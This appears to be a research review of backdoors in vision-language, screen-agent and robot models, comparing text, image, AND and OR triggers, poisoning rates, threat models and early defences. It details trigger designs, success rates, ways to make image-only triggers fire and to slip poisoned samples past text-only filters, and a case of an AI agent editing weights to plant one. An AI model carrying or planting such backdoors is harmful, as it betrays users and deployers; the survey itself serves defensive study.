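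The 0% for cube sorting also needs a qualification. The noise consists of two half-strength patterns, and the image-only examples contained just one of them in both training and testing. The result shows that the weakened image trigger does nothing alone, but it doesn't show this for the full trigger. In a comparison model whose noise was not split, the image-only test used the full pattern, and the backdoor fired on 12% of inputs.

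In cube sorting, the success rate with both triggers rose from 70% to 79% to 86% as the share of poisoned frames containing both went from 0.40 to 0.58 to 0.75, while the rate for single triggers stayed at 0%. In the GPT-J test, by contrast, halving the negatives made false firing ten times as common, though the half-strength noise makes the robot test easier to pass.

The third design adds a text trigger, the word "DISRUPT" in square brackets at the end of the instruction. With all three triggers present, the backdoor fired on 71% of cube-sorting inputs and 63% of pick-and-place inputs. It never fired with any of the six combinations of only one or two triggers. But the paper describes the partial training examples as leaving out the bracketed word, even though three of the six combinations are supposed to include it. If the test inputs also left it out, the results for those three combinations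 are not evidence about the text trigger.

A version of the first design, adapted for the larger model OpenVLA, comes closer to a text-and-image trigger because the attack writes joint positions into the prompt. OpenVLA has no separate input for them. With both triggers present, the backdoor fired on 31.8% to 54.8% of inputs, depending on the set of tasks. The results for this version don't include rates for each trigger alone, so they can't confirm that the backdoor needs both.

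### Experiments that train an OR rule

OR triggers are well known within a single kind of input. *LoRAScan* (2026) distinguishes attacks on language models in which each of several triggers works alone from attacks that need every trigger at once. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained one model to respond to three names as separate triggers, including "James Bond", using 150 poisoned examples for each. For images, *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) similarly distinguishes several independent marks from one trigger that combines them. Because each of these attacks uses only one kind of input, the model does not have to connect a word with an image.

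A limited search found one study that trains a backdoor to fire from a trigger in either the text or the image, Wang and colleagues' *When One Modality Rules Them All*. They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, on photos of celebrities' faces. They trained it to return the face unchanged when the input is clean, and to produce a fixed picture chosen by the attacker, such as a cat, when the input contains a trigger.

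The study pairs three image triggers with text triggers: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". The OR data contains equal numbers of examples with the text trigger, the image trigger and both, all with the attacker's picture as the output. The AND data contains only examples with both triggers. Because no examples show one trigger alone with a normal output, the model could learn any of the four rules.

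Wang and colleagues score each output by its similarity to the attacker's picture minus its similarity to the normal output. They then calculate each trigger's contribution, φ, as the average of two changes in this score, one from adding the trigger to a clean input and one from adding it to an input that already has the other trigger. It follows that

effect of a trigger alone = φ − ½ × interaction score.

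For the white box at a 5% poisoning rate, φ is 0.0060 and the interaction score is −0.0089, so the box alone raised the score by about 0.01. The same calculation gives the other values at 5%:

| Trigger pair | OR data: image only | OR data: text only | OR data: both | AND data: image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
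| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The model trained on the OR data learned something close to a text-only rule. If it had learned an OR rule, the three OR columns would be about equal. The OR data had thousands of examples in which the image trigger alone led to the attacker's picture, and the AND data had none, but the image trigger had hardly more effect with the OR data than with the AND data.

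Models could learn the marks. When they were trained with the image trigger alone, the attack succeeded on 60.9% to 77.6% of inputs, compared with 99.6% for the text trigger alone. The image trigger lost most of its effect only when training also included the text trigger. So an OR rule requires the right examples in every cell, but those examples do not guarantee one.

This result may not carry over to VLMs, because InstructPix2Pix produces pictures and handles text and images differently from VLMs. Also, none of the image triggers showed the words of its text trigger. The stop sign contains a word, but its text trigger was "latte coffee".

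The search found no study that trains an OR rule into a model that answers in text, and none that trains a model to respond to the same phrase whether it appears in the prompt or the picture. It also found no suitable model built for auditing exercises, in which researchers practise finding hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with behaviours such as secret geopolitical loyalties, but these are language models, so they can't be used to test a text-or-image trigger.

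### How often would each rule fire by accident?

The stealth argument for AND triggers can be put into numbers. Suppose that a trigger phrase appears by chance in 1 of 10,000 prompts and 1 of 1,000 images, and that the two are independent. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, the chances of firing are

OR: p + q − pq = 0.0010999, or about 11 in 10,000 inputs

AND: pq = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million inputs

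On a service that handles a million such inputs a day, the OR backdoor would fire by accident about 1,100 times a day and the AND backdoor about once every ten days. Images would cause about 10 of every 11 accidental OR firings, so an even rarer prompt phrase would barely help the attacker if the image trigger stayed as common.

This calculation assumes that each backdoor follows its rule perfectly. With the same frequencies but the rates that Walmer and colleagues measured for their optimised patch, the AND backdoor would fire on about 1 in 300,000 inputs. With the magenta patch, it would fire on about 1 in 43,000. Nearly all of these firings would come from inputs with only one trigger, which are so much more common than inputs with both that even a small error rate matters.

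The frequencies also have to include anything besides the trigger that sets off the backdoor. Syeda and Elmahallawy's second design combines the joint offset with the bracketed word "DISRUPT". The backdoor fired on 67% of inputs with "DISRUPT" in the brackets, and on 48% with "KEY", which was not in the training data.

The assumption that the two triggers appear independently is least realistic when both are the same phrase, because people often ask about text they can see in a picture. Someone who photographs a sign that reads "BadMagic" may well type "What does BadMagic mean?", which puts the phrase in both the image and the prompt.

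If 5% of users who upload an image containing the phrase also type it, both triggers appear in 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of inputs, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times as often as if they were independent. The OR rate falls only slightly, from 11 to 10.5 in 10,000, because an input with both triggers counts once. In the extreme case, where everyone who types the phrase also uploads an image of it, the AND backdoor fires on 1 in 10,000 inputs and the OR backdoor on 10 in 10,000. The AND rule then reduces accidental firing by a factor of only 10, compared with about 11,000 under independence.

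An attacker can keep most of the AND rule's advantage by choosing two unrelated triggers. For example, few people who begin a question with "consider" will also happen to upload a photo with the trigger patch in the middle.

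## Does a model trained with both triggers learn to use both?

Usually it doesn't. In most published tests, a model whose poisoned samples all contain both a typed word and an image mark learns to respond to the word and responds weakly or not at all to the mark.

### Why one trigger can be enough

When every poisoned sample carries both triggers, either one predicts the attacker's output perfectly. The model tends to learn whichever is easier, which researchers call shortcut learning.

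A toy calculation shows how a moderate difference between two triggers can become an almost complete one. Suppose a model computes the probability of the attacker's output as

p = σ(−5 + wₜsₜt + wᵢsᵢi), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

As before, t and i are 1 if the text or image trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The values sₜ and sᵢ are how strongly each trigger registers, and the weights wₜ and wᵢ start at zero. The −5 keeps p below 1% on clean inputs. On a sample with both triggers, each training step raises the two weights in proportion to

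(1 − p)sₜ and (1 − p)sᵢ.

If the word's signal is four times as strong as the mark's, its weight grows four times as fast. The formula multiplies each weight by its signal, so the word contributes 16 times as much to the sum. When the two triggers together bring p to 99.3%, the word alone gives 98.8% and the mark alone gives 1.2%. The error, 1 − p, is then under 1%, so further training on the same samples hardly changes either weight.

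A real VLM is far more complicated, but experiments can check two predictions from the calculation. Training longer on samples with both triggers should not make the image trigger work on its own, but adding poisoned samples with only the image trigger should, because the model still gets those samples wrong.

### A word and a patch in the same samples

The tests of paired triggers in *BackdoorVLM* support the first prediction. After LLaVA was trained to refuse on samples containing both "BadMagic" and the noise patch, it refused on 100.0% of inputs with the word alone, 0.0% with the patch alone and 100.0% with both. The backdoor therefore depended only on the text, rather than firing on either trigger (OR) or requiring both (AND). *BackdoorVLM* tested three trigger pairs on both models, with refusals, the added sentence and jailbreaks as the target behaviors. In every case, the text trigger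 alone worked at least 98.3% of the time, and the image trigger alone at most 3.6%.

Training with the word appears to have stopped the model from learning the patch. When the patch was the only trigger, its success rate rose within the first few of five epochs. When the model was trained on the pair for five epochs, with the same number of poisoned samples, the word worked almost perfectly after one epoch, but the patch alone stayed near zero throughout. These longer runs are better evidence than the 0.0% for the patch, because the patch also scored 0.0% on LLaVA when it was the only trigger. Training the pair at a 5% poisoning rate would be a stronger test, because the patch reached 99.0% at that rate when it was the only trigger.

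The image trigger contributes more when the backdoor changes what the model reports seeing. The table lists the percentage of cases in which the model calls a car a banana with the text trigger alone, the image trigger alone and both, in that order.

| Trigger pair | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" and noise patch | 74.2 / 0.0 / 77.5 | 29.8 / 5.7 / 38.8 |
| VL-Trojan: "zbw" and optimised patch | 66.2 / 0.0 / 68.3 | 51.4 / 3.2 / 55.9 |
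| MABA: symbols around words and blended pattern | 47.7 / 8.3 / 62.5 | 37.8 / 3.6 / 50.1 |
| Dual-Key: "Consider" and optimised patch | 22.6 / 9.7 / 36.4 | 14.5 / 11.2 / 26.5 |

On LLaVA, the image trigger added only two or three points to the two strongest text triggers and about 14 to the two weakest. Qwen's results follow roughly the same pattern. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a weak text trigger leaves more error for the image trigger to reduce. But the pairs also differ in their image triggers, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The Dual-Key patch, for example, came from a search for a patch that CLIP places close to the caption "a photo of a banana", so it may push the model towards the target by itself.

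For the Mona Lisa behaviour, the text triggers were again strong, working alone on 86.8% to 98.7% of inputs. Adding the image trigger raised this by at most 9.4 percentage points. None of these models learned a usable OR rule, because the image triggers rarely worked alone. In the best case across both behaviours, an image trigger alone worked on only 11.2% of inputs, and that model said "banana" on 4.8% of inputs with no trigger.

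### What single-trigger negatives change

*BackdoorVLM* then added two single-trigger negatives made from each poisoned sample, one with the text trigger and one with the image trigger. The refusal rates below are in the same order as before.

| Trigger pair | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" and noise patch | 79.1 / 0.0 / 81.7 | 9.8 / 0.0 / 93.6 |
| VL-Trojan | 9.3 / 0.0 / 98.8 | 5.8 / 0.0 / 98.4 |
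| MABA | 80.0 / 0.0 / 92.8 | 7.3 / 0.1 / 100.0 |

Qwen learned a rule close to AND from all three trigger pairs, while LLaVA did so only from the VL-Trojan pair. With "BadMagic" and the noise patch, LLaVA still relied on the word. Across all five behaviours, adding the patch raised its success rate by only 2.6 to 4.3 points over the word alone. The negatives reduced the word's jailbreak rate from 99.9% to 19.7% but did not teach LLaVA to require the patch. LLaVA may have failed to detect the patch reliably, as happened with the plain magenta patch in the original Dual-Key experiments.

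VL-Trojan's patch may have worked better on LLaVA than the noise patch because it was optimised, or because it was always in the bottom right corner while the noise patch's position changed from image to image.

The noise patch's result on Qwen is more surprising. When the patch was the only trigger, with the same number of poisoned samples, it produced refusals on 5.2% of inputs. When Qwen was trained on the word and patch as a pair, with negatives, adding the patch to the word raised the refusal rate from 9.8% to 93.6%. A model can evidently learn to rely on an image mark that looks too weak to learn when the training data includes near-identical examples that differ only in that mark. The negatives also doubled the number of training images with the patch, which may have helped.

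*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still overwhelms the image after this change, because the text trigger alone usually succeeds more often than the image trigger alone. This is a fair description of LLaVA with the noise patch, but it is misleading for VL-Trojan. A model that has learned an AND rule should have a zero success rate on the image trigger alone, and adding the patch to the text trigger raised LLaVA's refusal rate by 89.5 points.

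The negatives also increased the effect of the image trigger in the visual behaviours. VL-Trojan made LLaVA say "banana" on 2.1% of inputs with the text trigger alone and 62.6% with both triggers. With Dual-Key's optimised patch, Qwen's rate of Mona Lisa answers rose from 3.1% with the text trigger alone to 95.7% with both. So these models can use image triggers. But negatives train a model to answer normally when given only the image trigger, while an OR rule requires that trigger to activate the backdoor by itself.

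### Modality collapse in an image-editing model

The toy calculation's second prediction is that poisoned samples with only the image trigger will teach the model to respond to that trigger. This prediction failed in the available test, the OR data in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, the study of InstructPix2Pix.

Wang and colleagues use the term "backdoor modality collapse" for a model that learned from triggers in several kinds of input but reacts to only some of them. Their two measures are the contribution φ of each trigger, which they call Trigger Modality Attribution, and the interaction score, which they call Cross-Trigger Interaction. The contributions always add up to the backdoor's total effect:

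φ(image) + φ(text) = v(both) − v(neither).

If v ranges from 0 for a normal output to 1 for the attacker's output, the image and text each contribute 0.5 under both a perfect OR rule and a perfect AND rule. Only the interaction score distinguishes these two rules, at −1 for OR and +1 for AND. Under a text-only rule, the image contributes 0 and the text contributes 1.

Wang and colleagues trained 18 models, one for each combination of three trigger pairs, two kinds of training data (OR and AND) and three poisoning rates. The image trigger's contribution was between 0.004 and 0.14, and the text trigger's was between 0.74 and 1.00. The interaction score was always negative but never below −0.22. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative scores as redundancy or interference between the triggers. An attacker who wants an OR rule wants the triggers to be redundant, but the scores are much too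 close to zero to show that they are.

More image-only samples made little difference. Training at a 10% poisoning rate used about five times as many of them as the longer training run at 1%. The effect of the white box alone rose from about 0.02 to 0.07, and the effects of the eyeglasses and the stop sign barely changed. In some of the published examples, the eyeglasses image trigger did produce the attacker's cat, but the text trigger also worked on all of those photos.

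The simplest form of shortcut learning can't explain this. The image-only samples don't contain the trigger word, so relying on the word doesn't reduce the error on them. The image trigger also wasn't too weak to learn, since it worked on most inputs when it was the only trigger in training.

Wang and colleagues propose two causes:

- **Optimisation.** The text trigger may produce larger and more consistent gradients, the signals that tell training how to change the weights. Training then reduces the error fastest by strengthening the response to text, and the image trigger gets little of the adjustment.
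- **Feature space.** Images enter the model with many more dimensions than text, and the two kinds of features are imperfectly aligned. To reduce the error efficiently, the model may compress the image features and lose small details such as a trigger.

Both are hypotheses. The first would explain why the model learns the image trigger slowly, and recording the gradients from each kind of sample would test it. The second is harder to reconcile with the single-trigger runs, in which the same details survived well enough to set off the backdoor. For it to be true, the text trigger's presence would have to cause the model to discard those details.

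The clean task may also have favoured the text trigger. The model could return a clean face unchanged without using the caption, which only described the photo, so an odd word there had no use except as a trigger. But the model would normally copy a white box on the face along with the rest of the image, so the backdoor has to override that copying.

Text also dominated in the VLMs that *BackdoorVLM* tested, LLaVA and Qwen, when every poisoned sample had both triggers. These models produce text and have a very different design from image generators, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to image generators. The evidence that OR data fails comes from only one model, photos of faces and one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA itself probably isn't the obstacle, because LLaVA learned to refuse in response to the noise patch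 99.5% of the time with LoRA at a 5% poisoning rate. Whether LLaVA would learn an OR rule from suitable data is unknown.

### Does vision dominate in robot models?

In robots, by contrast, some evidence suggests that images matter more than wording. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into smooth arm movements. They chose visual triggers partly because they consider such models "vision-dominant", meaning that changes to the wording have little effect on what the robot does.

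They support this with two small tests of the unpoisoned model. In the first, they added "with cup" to the instruction "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and the robot still opened the drawer. In the second, they deleted "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot still put the bowl on the plate.

Each probe changed a single instruction. The added words didn't clearly call for a different action, so ignoring them was reasonable. The shortened instruction still gave the action and the destination, and the object to move was obvious from the scene. The probes show that π0 can tolerate small changes in wording, but a model that does so could still learn a strong response to a special word. An and colleagues trained no text trigger, so they couldn't compare the success rates of text and visual triggers.

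The visual triggers worked well on some tasks. With 10% of the training demonstrations poisoned, an upside-down cup in the scene made the robot fail on up to 100% of tests in one set of tasks. With an upright or fallen cup, the failure rate was only about 10%. The attack also changed the training procedure, so these results do not show that poisoned data alone would have been enough.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, made the comparison that the probes leave out. They trained separate backdoors with a visual trigger (a popcorn container placed in the scene), a text trigger (the word "magic" between asterisks) and both together, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The attack counted as a success only if the robot carried out the attacker's whole sequence of movements. The averages are over four sets of simulated tasks:

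| Model | Object only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.35% | 86.35% | 75.35% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.78% | 58.68% | 51.63% |
| π0-fast | 41.50% | 55.00% | 48.23% |

The word trigger worked better than the object trigger in all 12 combinations of model and task set. π0-fast is closely related to the model that An and colleagues probed, so a model's insensitivity to ordinary rewording seems to be a poor predictor of how well a text trigger will work.

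Combining the triggers lowered the average success rate from 66.68% for the word alone to 58.40%. Li and colleagues attribute this to interaction between the two kinds of input during learning. A model that ignored the popcorn container should have done as well as the one trained on the word alone, so the container may have made the word harder to learn. The rates for the two-trigger models cover only inputs with both triggers, so they can't show which rule those models learned.

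These results contradict the assumption that vision dominates whenever a model controls a robot. Text may not dominate in every robot model, though, because the outcome could change with the target movement, the poisoning rate or the size of the object in the camera's view.

### Consequences for an OR trigger

Training a model to respond to either a text or an image trigger (an OR backdoor) requires separate poisoned samples for the image trigger, and testing it requires a separate success rate for that trigger. If a test uses equal numbers of text-only and image-only triggers, a model that ignores images can still score 50% by responding to every text trigger, which might look like a moderately successful OR backdoor.

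A low image-only rate has at least two possible causes. Training a second model on the same image-only samples, with no text trigger in its data, can help tell them apart. If the second model's image trigger also fails, the mark is too weak or there are too few samples. If it works, the likely cause is competition from the text trigger, as it was for InstructPix2Pix.

Using a picture of the text trigger as the image trigger might narrow the imbalance, but no experiment described here has tested this. In every pair so far, the image trigger was unrelated to the text trigger, so the model had to learn two separate associations. The typed word "BadMagic" and a picture of it might instead produce a shared representation inside the language model. Learning the text trigger would then also partly teach the model the image trigger.

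The toy calculation can show how much overlap this would take. Let r be the strength with which the drawn word activates the feature that the typed word uses, as a fraction of the typed word's own effect. If the two words together activate that feature no more than the typed word alone, the probability for the drawn word alone becomes

p = σ(−5 + 0.59 + 9.41r).

With no overlap, this is the 1.2% from before. It rises to 11% for r = 0.25 and 57% for r = 0.5. A substantial resemblance could therefore make the drawn word a working trigger without any image-only samples, but a slight one would have little effect.

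The shared-space argument in Wang and colleagues' *Under the Skin* offers only limited support, because image tokens are usually far from any typed word's vector. Any overlap would probably have to arise in later layers.

It may also matter less that the typed and drawn triggers share a meaning than that they are the same string. Huang and colleagues suggested that words are easier to learn than patches because they have a meaning, but VL-Trojan's "zbw" means nothing and still produced refusals on 100.0% of inputs by itself. Its advantage over patches more likely comes from the same tokens appearing every time. A drawn trigger would then benefit from the typed one only if the model recognised it as that string.

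A fair test would pair the typed trigger "BadMagic" with each of three image triggers: the drawn word "BadMagic", a different drawn word of similar length and legibility, and a noise patch. If both drawn words beat the patch by the same amount on image-only inputs, lettering is easier to learn than noise. The results would support the hypothesis only if the drawn "BadMagic" outperformed the other drawn word.

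## Who could plant such a backdoor, and who could fire it?

The person who plants a backdoor and the person who fires it may be strangers. The planter must be able to influence the model through its training data, a service that fine-tunes it, or the weights that people download. Whoever fires the backdoor on purpose only has to know the trigger and control some part of the model's input. For example, one person could publish an altered invoice-reading model. Months later, a supplier who has learned the trigger could fire the backdoor by sending an invoice containing it to a company that uses the model.

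### Access needed to plant it

The attackers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) can add text documents to a language model's pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total, but they know nothing about the model's design or the software that will run it. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, they could still add a billion.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so an attacker needs fewer examples. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), 100 poisoned samples, or 2.5% of the data, gave an attack success rate of 97.13% against an agent that calls software tools. The paper also covers attackers who tamper with the environment where developers record training examples, and attackers who supply a backdoored model that developers then fine-tune on clean data.

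A small number of malicious examples can still be a large share of the training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the BadAgent attack used at most 500 malicious examples, but half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned in its main experiments. An outsider who contributes to a public dataset could more plausibly poison 1% of the data, the rate in *BackdoorVLM*.

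A company that trains or hosts models for others can control both the data and the training procedure. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assume such an attacker in *Hidden Ghost Hand*. Dabholkar and colleagues instead assume that the attacker downloads a finished open model, edits its weights and uploads the result, perhaps under a similar name. An insider could also tamper with a model a company already uses.

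It is hard to teach a model an OR trigger, which fires from either text or image input, so the attacker's type of access matters. An attacker who controls the training or the weights can test the model and keep adjusting it until each trigger works alone. Someone who only contributes data may get one attempt, with no chance to check the model before its release, and could easily end up with a backdoor that fires only from text.

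### Access needed to fire it

A user or developer normally writes the prompt. An and colleagues chose visual triggers for robots partly because an attacker can't easily add trigger words to a user's prompt unnoticed. Images often come from people who have no access to the prompt, such as the sender of a document, the owner of a web page or someone who puts up a road sign.

Suppose 50 employees of a company can upload invoices to a model and type questions about them, while 2,000 suppliers can only send the invoices. The number of people who could fire a backdoor without help depends on its rule:

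| Rule | People who could fire it alone |
|---|---|
| Text-only | 50 |
| Image-only | 2,050 |
| AND | 50 |
| OR | 2,050 |

An OR rule lets 41 times as many people fire the backdoor as a text-only or AND rule. It adds nobody here compared with an image-only rule, although employees can now type the trigger. It would add people in a service where some users can only type. These numbers are upper limits, since people who don't know the trigger could fire the backdoor only by accident. They also depend on the image trigger working reliably.

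An AND rule, which requires both an image trigger and a text trigger, does not always stop a supplier from firing the backdoor. If the text trigger is a common word such as "consider", a supplier could send an invoice containing the image trigger and wait for an employee to type the word.

Strangers can also trigger a backdoor through text that the model reads while it works. BadAgent used "active" triggers in the user's input and "passive" triggers in the agent's surroundings. These triggers made the agent click a malicious page element or buy a product the attacker chose. One trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is a string of ten half-width Japanese full stops, which an attacker could put on a web page. *Malice in Agentland* used a hidden element in a page's code, which the agent could read but the user could not see. A hidden element would not appear in a screenshot,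 so an attacker would need a visible trigger, such as a word displayed on the page, for an agent that works only from screenshots.

### TrojanMaxxing and document reading

Dabholkar and colleagues' *TrojanMaxxing* tests an attack in which a stranger controls only the image. The victim uses a model to answer questions about documents, and the stranger supplies an image of a document without knowing what the question will be. When the image contains the trigger, the model is meant to answer "1337", whatever the document says.

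The trigger is a faint pattern of pixel changes, not a rendered word. No pixel changes by more than 4 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered document looks the same to a person. The backdoor fires only from image input.

Dabholkar and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, edit the weights of two small open models directly, without poisoned training data or any further training. The edits changed 0.014% of the weights in PaliGemma-3B and 0.003% in Qwen2-VL-2B, and the agent's fees were $10 and $21, respectively.

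They tested the models on TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, DocVQA, which asks about documents, and SROIE, a collection of scanned receipts. The table shows how often the trigger produced exactly "1337":

| Model | TextVQA | DocVQA | SROIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 96% | 78% |

On unaltered images, scores on DocVQA and SROIE, which run from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.002, and accuracy on TextVQA changed by less than 0.1%.

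The 78% reflects a problem with tall, narrow receipts. Qwen2-VL-2B gave the target answer every time when the receipt's height was less than 1.5 times its width, but only 55% of the time when it was two to three times its width. Even when the attack failed, the model gave a garbled version of "1337" instead of the correct answer.

The same approach worked on three models that screen images for harmful content. When the trigger was present, they rated as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. This threat applies well to content moderation, because the person who uploads an image has a reason to want it approved but no control over the prompt.

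The document results have limits. "1337" would be a strange answer to a question about a date or a shop's name, so someone might notice it. A fraudster would want a believable false total, which is a harder target because it depends on the question. Dabholkar and colleagues also applied the pattern directly to image files. They did not print the altered documents and then photograph or scan them, and such small pixel changes might not survive that. Clear lettering probably would, which is one reason an attacker might prefer a rendered word despite its visibility. But nobody has shown that weight edits can make a model respond to one particular word in an image.

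### Agents that operate screens

A screen-operating agent takes screenshots and responds with actions such as clicking and typing, so anyone who can put something on the screen controls part of the agent's input.

In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the app icon in a phone notification as the trigger, so an attacker can fire the backdoor by sending the victim an ordinary message through that app. Different icons produce different actions. A TikTok notification makes the agent declare its task complete, and a Discord notification makes it click a chosen point. The agents take a screenshot every two or three seconds and notifications usually stay visible for two to five seconds, so most should appear in at least one screenshot.

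With three icons as triggers, the average ASR was between 90.19% and 95.87% on four versions of the agents. Luo and colleagues also tried prompt injection, using notifications that contained written commands, but its average success rate was at most 2.54%. The high success rates for the icons therefore come from the poisoning, not from a general tendency to obey notifications.

All of these tests used recorded screens rather than working phones. Because the triggers are notifications from popular apps, ordinary notifications would also fire the backdoor. A TikTok notification from a friend, for example, has the same icon as one from the attacker. Users would soon notice that the agent stopped working whenever TikTok sent a notification.

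A notification also shows text, which the sender of a message often chooses. If the message contained a trigger phrase, it would reach the agent as a rendered-text trigger, and the user could fire the same backdoor by typing the phrase. Luo and colleagues did not test this. They considered special text patterns too easy to detect, though an ordinary phrase might attract less suspicion.

In Cheng and colleagues' attack, the victim fires the backdoor without knowing it. The trigger combines the victim's typed request, such as one to change a setting, with another condition, such as the steps the agent has already taken. The agent then adds a harmful action and still completes the request. Cheng and colleagues report attack accuracy of up to 99.7% on two benchmarks of phone tasks. No outsider has to send anything, but whoever planted the backdoor can't choose when it fires.

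The other published triggers for screen agents are also marks rather than words. In *VisualTrap* (2025), a mark on the screen makes the agent click in the wrong place even when its written plan is correct. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes ScreenHijack, which adds an imperceptible pattern to screenshots.

### Driving and robot tests

Tests with real cameras are rarer. In this literature, a "physical" trigger may be an object in a simulator, in a real photo, or in front of a working robot. The mugs that fire the backdoor in *BadVLA* (2025), for example, appear in simulated scenes.

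In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assume that a carmaker gets its model from a malicious supplier, and that anyone can fire the backdoor by bringing an everyday object into view. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on street scenes with digitally added objects, then tested it on 100 real photos of people holding balloons. The model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of the photos, though no car acted on the advice. The rate was 89.5% for test images with digitally added balloons, so the backdoor carried over well to real photos.

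Distance and viewing angle could also affect whether a word on a sign triggers a backdoor. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested backdoors in object detectors, which are not VLMs, with a camera 1 to 5 metres from the trigger and at angles from 15° to 165°. Fixed patterns became much less reliable as distance and angle changed. Training the model to respond to the general appearance of a basketball worked better. A word might also work better than a fixed pattern if the model recognises it from different angles, but only while the letters remain legible.

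Li and colleagues tested a physical robot arm controlled by π0-fast. To trigger the backdoor, someone had to type "magic" between asterisks and place a blue cube in view. The arm then carried out the attacker's full sequence of movements in 50% of trials, for example by putting fried chicken in the bin. It completed only 60% of ordinary tasks without the trigger, so some failed attacks may reflect the robot's limited skill. Li and colleagues did not report separate results for the word and the cube on the physical arm, so the word may have been mainly responsible for triggering the attack, as it was in simulation.

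The physical tests also included TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the robot drop what it is holding. With a blue cube as the trigger, it succeeded in 20% of trials on the arm. In simulation, its visual trigger, a red dot, had worked 94% of the time on the same type of model. Because the triggers differed, the lower success rate may not be due only to the move to a real robot.

The table compares the access each attack requires and the setting of each test. None of the triggers requires reading a word from a camera image.

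| Attack | Access to plant | What fires it | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Fine-tunes and distributes a model | Notification with an app icon | Recorded phone screens |
| Cheng and colleagues | Controls training | Typed request and state of the task | Phone-task benchmarks |
| Ni and colleagues | Supplies the model | Object in the street | Edited images and real photos |
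| Wang and colleagues (graffiti) | Poisons fine-tuning data | Graffiti and a translated question | Digitally edited street scenes |
| Li and colleagues | Poisons 4% of demonstrations | Typed word and visible object | Simulation and a physical arm |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy (first design) | Poisons demonstrations | Changed starting position and noise in each camera frame | Individual recorded frames |

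Syeda and Elmahallawy's first design is harder for an outsider to fire than the others, because adding noise to every frame requires access to the camera feed. The sticker attacks on robots in simulated homes used written words, but those robots had no backdoor.

### Real incidents

All the evidence described here comes from experiments, and none of it documents a real attack with a text-or-image backdoor. This absence is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because victims could mistake a single wrong answer for an ordinary error, and few would think to look for a trigger.

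Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call the threat "real and strategic" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. They argue that organisations rely on public datasets and pretrained models that no single organisation can fully check. This suggests that attackers have opportunities to plant backdoors, but it doesn't show how often they do so.

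Finding a trigger in a deployed model would not prove that someone planted it. TrojAI found that models can develop weaknesses similar to backdoors by learning misleading patterns from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grass. An attacker could exploit such a weakness without access to training.

### Deliberate backdoors for research

Researchers also plant backdoors to test detection methods. TrojAI, which began in 2020, built sets of models with known backdoors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard for detectors. Because the testers know which models have backdoors, they can count missed backdoors and false alarms.

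A harmless backdoor can also help researchers study how triggers work inside a model. The developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted one during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used this model because the trigger is fully known and its effect is easy to measure. A VLM that switched languages whether the phrase was typed or drawn in an image would let researchers study an OR trigger without teaching the model anything dangerous.

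In principle, a backdoor could also serve as an ownership mark. If a suspected copy of a model responds to the owner's secret trigger, that suggests it came from the owner's model. An OR trigger could be convenient because the owner could test products that accept only text or only images. A limited search found no ownership mark of this kind.

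## How can such a backdoor be found or disabled?

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, in each input as it arrives, or in the model's answers. At any of these stages, a defence that covers only text or only images can miss the other trigger of a backdoor that fires from either (an OR backdoor). All published results for the backdoor defences described here come from triggers other than words rendered in images.

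### Training data

Removing the poisoned samples before training prevents the model from learning the backdoor. In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues mention a filter called BYE, which looks for training samples with abnormal attention between image and text and needs no clean data for comparison. A simpler check is to count which phrases repeatedly appear with the same answer. If "BadMagic" appears in 100 questions and the answer to all 100 is the same refusal, that alone is reason to suspect a backdoor.

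Counting phrases in the typed text misses samples where the phrase appears only in the image. Suppose an attacker adds 200 poisoned samples to 20,000 clean ones, half with the phrase typed and half with it drawn in the image. Checking the typed text removes 100 poisoned samples and leaves the other 100, about 0.5% of the data. Training on those creates a backdoor that fires only from image input.

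Removing only the typed samples could even strengthen the image trigger, because competition from typed triggers weakened image triggers in Wang and colleagues' image-editing study. That is a good reason to extract the text from training images and include it in the count.

### Checking the weights

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, but if the model is supposed to be an exact copy of an official release, comparing the two files will reveal any change. This would expose even edits as small as those in *TrojanMaxxing*, whether the trigger is text or an image.

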